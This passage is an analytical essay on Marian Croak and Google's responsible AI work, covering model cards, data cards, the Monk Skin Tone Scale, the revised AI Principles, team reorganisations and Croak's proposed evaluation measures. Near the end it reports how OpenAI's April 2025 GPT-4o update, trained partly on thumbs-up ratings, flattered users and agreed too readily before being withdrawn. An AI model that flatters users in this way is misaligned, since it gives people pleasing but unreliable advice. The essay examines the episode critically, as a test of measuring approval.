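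Model cards require less information about how a company made its model. Mitchell and colleagues said that a card need not reveal proprietary training techniques, and that details of the training data might be impossible to provide. This probably made the format easier for companies to adopt, but it also let them leave out information about training data, which "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" later identified as the source of much of the danger in large language models.

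Data cards partly fill that gap. *Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) describes two years of developing them with 12 teams at a large technology company, which produced 22 cards. Zaldivar had also worked on model cards. The template covers 31 aspects of a dataset, including where the data came from, how people collected and labelled them, and what they are suitable for. Teams also use it to record reasons that a reader could not work out from the data alone. Writing a card could improve the dataset too, for example by making a team consider why so many values were unknown.

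Pushkarna and colleagues reported that people in their studies found documents meant to provide transparency were often opaque. The researchers also warned against standards that become wholly automatic or turn into checklists. The automatic production of cards that Doshi had described to Tech Brew carries that risk. They restricted data cards to readers with access to technical expertise and recommended other documents for the public. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) reports a similar concern that model cards may suit practitioners and regulators better than the people a model affects. Croak had told Jana that her staff worked directly with the people affected, but her organisation's best-known documents were mainly for other readers.

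Model cards have nevertheless spread far beyond Google. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 of them and found that having a card moderately increased a model's downloads. This gives developers a practical reason to write one, though more downloads do not mean the card is accurate.

### The Monk Skin Tone Scale

To break down results by skin tone, researchers need a way to record it. They had usually used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed to predict how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. It began with four types, and its makers later added two darker ones. Critics say it is still skewed towards light skin, so it can hide differences among people with darker skin.

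Ellis Monk, a Harvard sociologist who studies discrimination by skin tone, made a ten-shade alternative in 2019. Harvard Gazette's *Teaching algorithms about skin tones* (2022) reports that when his wife was pregnant, the couple wondered what skin tone their child would have, and she urged him to develop a better scale. He drew on his research in the United States and Brazil and consulted social psychologists and underrepresented communities. Croak's organisation worked with him to test the scale and bring it into Google's products, and in May 2022 Google released it for anyone to use.

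The scale's ten shades are a compromise, because more shades would describe people more precisely but make it harder for the people labelling photographs to agree. In a US study that Google ran, participants thought the scale represented their own skin better than the Fitzpatrick scale did, and as well as a cosmetics company's 40-shade range.

In *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023) then examined how reliably people could apply Monk's skin tone scale. They released 1,515 images and 31 videos of 19 people in different poses and lighting to help others train their annotators. Monk, a co-author, approved the reference labels. The annotators' typical answers matched these labels well, even in difficult lighting. This is good evidence that people can learn to use the scale as he intended, but it is not an independent check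 on whether he drew the categories in the right places.

Location also made a difference. Schumann and colleagues asked five professional photographers in India and five in the United States to label the same pictures. The two groups differed significantly on three images, and in the examples given the Indian photographers chose lighter shades. With so many images, chance could explain a few such differences, but a larger experiment with trained annotators in five regions also found systematic variation. Schumann and colleagues therefore recommend using annotators from varied backgrounds and getting more labels for each image. Otherwise a company might conclude that a dataset is diverse when its annotators merely see skin tone differently from the people in the pictures.

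Google used the scale to let people narrow image searches for makeup by skin tone and to improve how its Pixel phones photograph darker skin. Monk told the Harvard Gazette that a search for "cute babies" might once have returned almost only white babies. Engineers can use the scale to measure whether a correction to such results has worked.

### Effects on Google's products

Croak wrote in her review that research on counterfactual data augmentation for SafeSearch, Google's filter for explicit results, had reduced "unexpected shocking Search results by 30%", especially for searches about ethnicity, sexual orientation and gender. She did not say who judged the results shocking, how many searches Google tested, or over what period. If the figure is right, the reduction is a substantial benefit for people who search for their own identity and get pornography or abuse.

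It is not evidence for counterfactual logit pairing, however. Data augmentation adds altered sentences to the training data with the same labels as the originals, but doesn't penalise the model for scoring the two versions differently. In experiments by Garg and colleagues, it worked much less well than logit pairing, reducing the gap on non-toxic comments only from 0.140 to 0.127. SafeSearch is a different system, so data augmentation may have worked better there.

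According to Kanebridge News, Croak also told the *Wall Street Journal* event in May 2021 that her team had helped develop an algorithm that detected abnormal heart rhythms from a fingertip on an Android phone. The team found more errors and variability for people with darker skin, which Google had to address before release.

The newspaper did not name the product, but it was probably the heart-rate feature of the Google Fit app, which measures how fast the heart beats, not whether its rhythm is abnormal. Each heartbeat changes the amount of blood in the fingertip, and the phone's camera detects the resulting change in colour. Melanin absorbs light, so darker skin could plausibly make that change harder to detect.

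Bae, Borac and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective validation of smartphone-based heart rate and respiratory rate measurement algorithms*, tested the feature on 95 people, about a third of them with dark skin. The average error was 1.8% for the group with the lightest skin, 1.3% for the middle group and 1.8% for the darkest, and the differences were not significant. This fits Croak's account that Google dealt with the problem, but Bae and colleagues do not report the earlier errors or say who found them. They also tested only one model of phone, in controlled conditions, and three quarters of the participants were women. The trial ended in December 2020, so if this is the product Croak meant, some of the work probably came before her appointment.

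The clearest case of restraint was Google's decision not to release Imagen, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. In her review, Croak says her organisation helped with documentation, benchmarks and an analysis of the effects on society for models including Imagen. In early tests, Google found that the model favoured lighter skin and tended to match Western gender stereotypes when it showed people at work. Google gave these findings among its reasons in its report for 2022, and its reasons also included the largely unfiltered web data behind the model. How much Croak's staff influenced the decision is unknown.

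### Use in 2025 and 2026

Model cards have lasted best. Google's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers 2025, lists them as part of the company's process for launching AI, and Google published one for its Gemini 3 model. Stress testing has also continued, though in much of it staff and automated systems now attack a model to find out how people might misuse it.

It is less clear whether Google's product teams still use data cards, counterfactual logit pairing or the maturity questionnaire. The Monk scale is used outside the company. *Ellis Monk's research highlighted in The Harvard Gazette* (2026), published by the Harvard Department of Sociology in May, reported that the scale was helping to make medical diagnostic tools more accurate for patients with dark skin.

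## Risk, human control and how to judge AI, 2022 to 2026

On 2 November 2022, four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google showed reporters its latest AI work at an event in New York called AI@. According to Gizmodo's *Google Tries to Course Correct on Responsbile AI*, Croak warned there about toxic and biased output, deepfakes that further damage trust in the news, and misinformation that makes it hard to tell what is real. She wanted research that would give users more control, so that they would collaborate with an AI system instead of letting it take full control of a situation.

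This is control in the everyday sense that the person using a tool still makes the decisions. AI safety researchers usually use "loss of control" to mean that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. Neither Gizmodo nor VentureBeat reports that Croak raised that danger, though both gave her talk only a few paragraphs.

One reason to prefer collaboration in 2022 was that the models produced poor work on their own. At the same event Douglas Eck, a research director at Google, described a workshop in which professional authors wrote fiction with LaMDA, Google's conversational model. Eck said that using it to write full stories was "a dead end" and that it was more useful for adding "spice". That reason weakens as models improve, and a preference for collaboration then has to rest on something else, such as the value to people of making their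 own decisions.

Croak also said that the AI Principles put users, safety and the avoidance of harm "above what our typical business considerations are". She said Google attacked its own systems "constantly and continuously" to find their weaknesses, and set benchmarks with results that people could verify. "I don't want the principles to just be words on paper," she added. She hoped that in the coming years Google would build responsible AI into its technical infrastructure, so that her staff would not have to persuade product teams one at a time.

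### The joint paper of January 2023

Two months later Croak signed Google's *Why we focus on AI (and to what end)* with Pichai, Dean, DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, and James Manyika, Google's senior vice president for technology and society. It is a statement of company policy, and there is no way to tell which of the five contributed what. Some of the wording is close to Croak's talk, but the five executives stated as fact what she had expressed as a hope: "More than words on paper, we apply our AI Principles in practice."

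They listed nine circumstances in which AI poses a risk:

- it does not perform as intended
- it relies on data that nobody has handled appropriately
- a developer releases it too early or with too little testing
- developers or users misapply it
- it creates or amplifies social bias
- it makes cybersecurity worse
- it spreads misinformation or makes things up
- it seems to have abilities that it lacks, as when people see human traits in a chatbot
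- it worsens inequality or does other economic harm, including to workers

The item about chatbots resembles a point in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the paper that Google had wanted Gebru to withdraw. Nothing on the list concerns catastrophe or people losing control of AI. The phrase "does not perform as intended" is broad enough to cover a system that resists its operators, but the examples that follow it are safety, quality and accuracy.

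The omission is weak evidence of what each signatory believed. In May 2023 Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He also signed the company paper that left this out, so Croak could have held the same view and signed it too. The copy of the paper on Google's website links to a report from February 2025, so Google has edited it since 2023.

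The executives wrote that they wanted to work on responsible AI in ways that "help shape but don't slow down innovation". This is hard to reconcile with putting safety above business. When testers find a serious fault shortly before a launch, the company can delay the product or release it with the fault.

### The 2025 revision of the AI Principles

The five executives had also said that Google would "continually interpret and update" its principles. Google replaced them on 4 February 2025. The new version has three headings (bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaboration) and drops the 2018 list of applications that Google would not pursue, which included weapons, and surveillance that breached international norms.

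Google now commits to developing AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks, and to using human oversight to keep its work in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The 2018 principles contained much the same test of benefits against risks, but they also ruled out weapons whatever their benefits. The revised principles drop that ban, so Google can judge weapons by the same test as other uses of AI.

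Hassabis and Manyika announced the change, arguing that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Croak did not sign the announcement. Neither the editorial she co-wrote that spring nor her 2026 profile in TIME mentions the revision, so neither is evidence of what she thought of it.

Google still calls the principles its "north star standards" in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (2026). In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes his attempt from inside the company to stop its AI deal with the Pentagon, and reports that Hassabis insisted the principles "haven't changed". They have changed since 2018, though they may not have changed since February 2025.

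### From Google Research to DeepMind to global affairs

Google also kept changing where its responsibility staff worked. In April 2023 it combined DeepMind with the Brain team from Google Research to form Google DeepMind. Responsible AI stayed in Google Research, which Manyika took over, according to Fortune (2023). Many of the people who built Google's largest models were no longer in the same division as Croak's organisation.

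A year later Pichai announced in a note to employees, *Building for our AI future*, that the responsible AI teams in Google Research would move to Google DeepMind, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams had recently joined Trust and Safety, a central group that was doing more testing of AI. Pichai expected the moves to clarify who was accountable for what. He also said Google was standardising its requirements for launching AI features, which is close to what Croak had meant by building responsibility into the system. By 2026 Google was describing its approach as "fully embedded within our product development and research lifecycles".

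Pichai ended the note by warning that Google was a business and not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". The warning was for the whole company, but a researcher whose job is to report unwelcome findings could reasonably wonder when a finding would count as a disruptive issue.

The Responsible Innovation team, which reviewed projects against the AI Principles, lost its leader early in 2024, and Google was restructuring the team, according to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. A spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details. The team was already part of global affairs, the division that also handles lobbying and public policy.

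In August 2026 Erin Woo of the *Wall Street Journal* reported, from an internal email, that about 90 more staff, who worked on AI responsibility at Google DeepMind, would move to global affairs. Hassabis had recently given up his post as chief executive of Google DeepMind without a successor, and three engineers told *Fortune* (2026) that the rest of the company was absorbing the lab. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates the wider reorganisation to early September.

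Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026) says the team tests whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and studies the psychological effects of chatbots on users. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, staff feared that they would lose independence and see less of the work on Gemini, Google's main model. Without seeing that work, they might not know which questions to ask. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in Google DeepMind, but managers refused.

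Google replied that many teams across the company work on safety, and that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products". That may be true, but in 2024 Pichai had moved responsibility staff to put them closer to the people who build the models. Google did not explain in its statement why that had become less important.

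There is a case for moving testers out of the lab whose models they test, because they then no longer answer to managers who want to release those models. But global affairs is an odd place to put them, since that division lobbies for Google and has its own reasons to want the models to look safe. The objections come from unnamed staff, reported by a single newspaper, and are predictions that do not show Google's testing has become worse.

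### Croak's position after 2024

It is unclear which of these moves affected Croak's organisation. Pichai's note mentions neither her nor the organisation by name, and the reports from August 2026 do not connect her with the 90 staff. The best clue is her job title, which has changed over time and appears in two forms in 2026.

Sources give Marian Croak different titles at Google. The company's author page for its blog calls her *Marian Croak, VP, Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology*. In spring 2025, the National Academy of Engineering's quarterly *The Bridge* listed her as vice president of "Society-Centered AI and Foundational ML" (machine learning). In 2026, *Marian Rogers Croak*, a profile by NCWIT, an American group that promotes women in computing, has "Human Centered AI and Foundational ML", as does *The Art of Possible*, a page by the festival MVAAFF for a documentary about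 her. But NCWIT used the older title when it gave her an award the same year, and so did TIME.

Croak's newer titles resemble the language of Google Research. When Pichai moved the responsible AI teams out of Google Research, he left it with three areas: computing systems, foundational machine learning and algorithms, and applied science and society. Croak's 2025 title nearly repeats two of them. Google Research had also already used the phrase "society-centered AI". *Emerging practices for Society-Centered AI* (Sinha and Matias, 2023) applied it to work with communities on problems such as climate change and health care. By 2025, William Isaac was head of responsible research at Google DeepMind.

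Croak therefore probably stayed in Google Research and took on more basic research, while some or all of her responsible AI staff left for Google DeepMind. If that is right, she was not in charge of the team that Google moved in August 2026, although people who once worked for her may have been on it. Some profiles still used her old title, which counts somewhat against this, but organisations often copy old biographies.

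Isaac and Croak edited the spring 2025 issue of *The Bridge*. Their introduction lists concerns about safety, misuse, misinformation and "value alignment", the problem of getting AI to act according to human values. Value alignment goes beyond the risks that reporters noted in Croak's 2022 talk. The editors mostly ask questions, such as how to govern AI without holding back innovation, and leave the answers to their contributors.

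The journal lets its guest editors choose the topics and authors. The opening article, on how to evaluate generative AI, has nine authors, including Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had fired the day after it announced Croak's appointment. Isaac is another of the nine, so he may have arranged the invitation. The article calls for a science of evaluation that draws on medicine and civil engineering. In another article, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg propose dashboards that would show users in real time what is happening inside an AI system. These would help with the kind of control Croak had asked for in 2022, because users can hardly steer a system without knowing what it is doing.

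### What Croak wants to measure

In TIME's *Marian Croak*, a profile published on 27 August 2026 in the magazine's list of influential people in AI, Croak proposed judging models by user sentiment, cultural intelligence and lasting value. Developers usually compare models by technical benchmark scores and by how quickly they start to answer, but Croak wants comparisons to include what she called "the human dimension". The profile reports that research on her proposed measures already feeds into Google's models and that she wants the whole industry to adopt them.

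She also said that AI should "not default to automation" but should be an assistant that people work with, preserving the social dynamics and human judgment that machines struggle to reproduce. She had expressed much the same preference in 2022. Her position allows automation, but requires whoever wants to take the person out of a task to justify it.

TIME discloses a technology partnership with Google. The profile cites no study and does not define the three measures, so the proposal is still far from a test that a rival company could run. Google Research's publications page *Reena Jana* lists a related 2026 study of trust in generative AI by the Ad Council Research Institute in partnership with Google. Trust differs from all three of Croak's measures, and more of it is not always better, because people should trust a model only if it is reliable.

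Three weeks after the profile, Manyika (2026) wrote in *Building AI to accelerate science and improve lives* that "the true measure of AI is who it helps". This standard sounds like Croak's but differs from it. Croak's measures, at least as TIME describes them, are mostly about the experience of people who use a model. A flood forecast that runs without any human involvement would do very well by Manyika's measure, because it can help millions of people who never use an AI product.

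### Problems with measuring approval

An episode at OpenAI is a good test of the proposal, although it happened more than a year earlier and did not involve Croak. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Three days later OpenAI began to withdraw the update because the model's responses had become flattering and too agreeable, even when users were angry or about to do something rash.

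OpenAI said it had started using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and that this had probably weakened other signals that kept flattery in check. Users had liked the new version in trials before the release. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the ratings and its other tests looked good. A comparison based on user sentiment alone could have ranked the flattering model above the one it replaced.

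Croak's third measure might have revealed the problem, since advice that pleases someone today can look bad a month later. The episode is a reason to measure lasting value as well as sentiment, though someone has to decide how much each counts when they conflict.

Suppose two models tutor children in mathematics. When a child gets stuck, Model A gives the answer, and 92% of the children say they like it. Model B makes them try again first, and 82% like it. A month later, the children who used A can solve 55% of similar problems without help, and those who used B can solve 70%. (All these figures are invented.) If sentiment and lasting value count equally, B scores 76 and A scores 73.5. If sentiment counts twice as much, A scores 79.7 and B scores 78. The choice of weights decides which model looks better, even though the children's answers and test results are the same in both cases.

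Lasting value also takes much longer to measure than sentiment. A fair trial would assign people to models at random, wait, and then check something other than their opinion, such as what they had learned or whether they regretted a decision. Companies now replace their leading models within months, so the model may no longer be on sale when the result arrives. Sentiment can be measured the same day, so a team in a hurry will be tempted to rely on it.

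Judging a model's cultural intelligence requires deciding whose definition to use, a question Croak asked about fairness in 2021. Local users could give high scores to a model that repeats their prejudices about a minority in the same country. The company could use experts instead, but it would have to choose them. Developers would also need to report results for each culture separately, as model cards do for other groups.

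None of the three measures, as TIME describes them, clearly covers people who are affected by AI but do not use it. For example, a bank's staff may be very happy with a model that wrongly rejects loan applicants, who never get to rate it.

User sentiment may even work against Croak's other wish. Many people would happily let a machine do an entire tedious job, and would rate a model that did it higher than one that kept asking for their judgment. A developer who trained on those ratings would end up with more automation.
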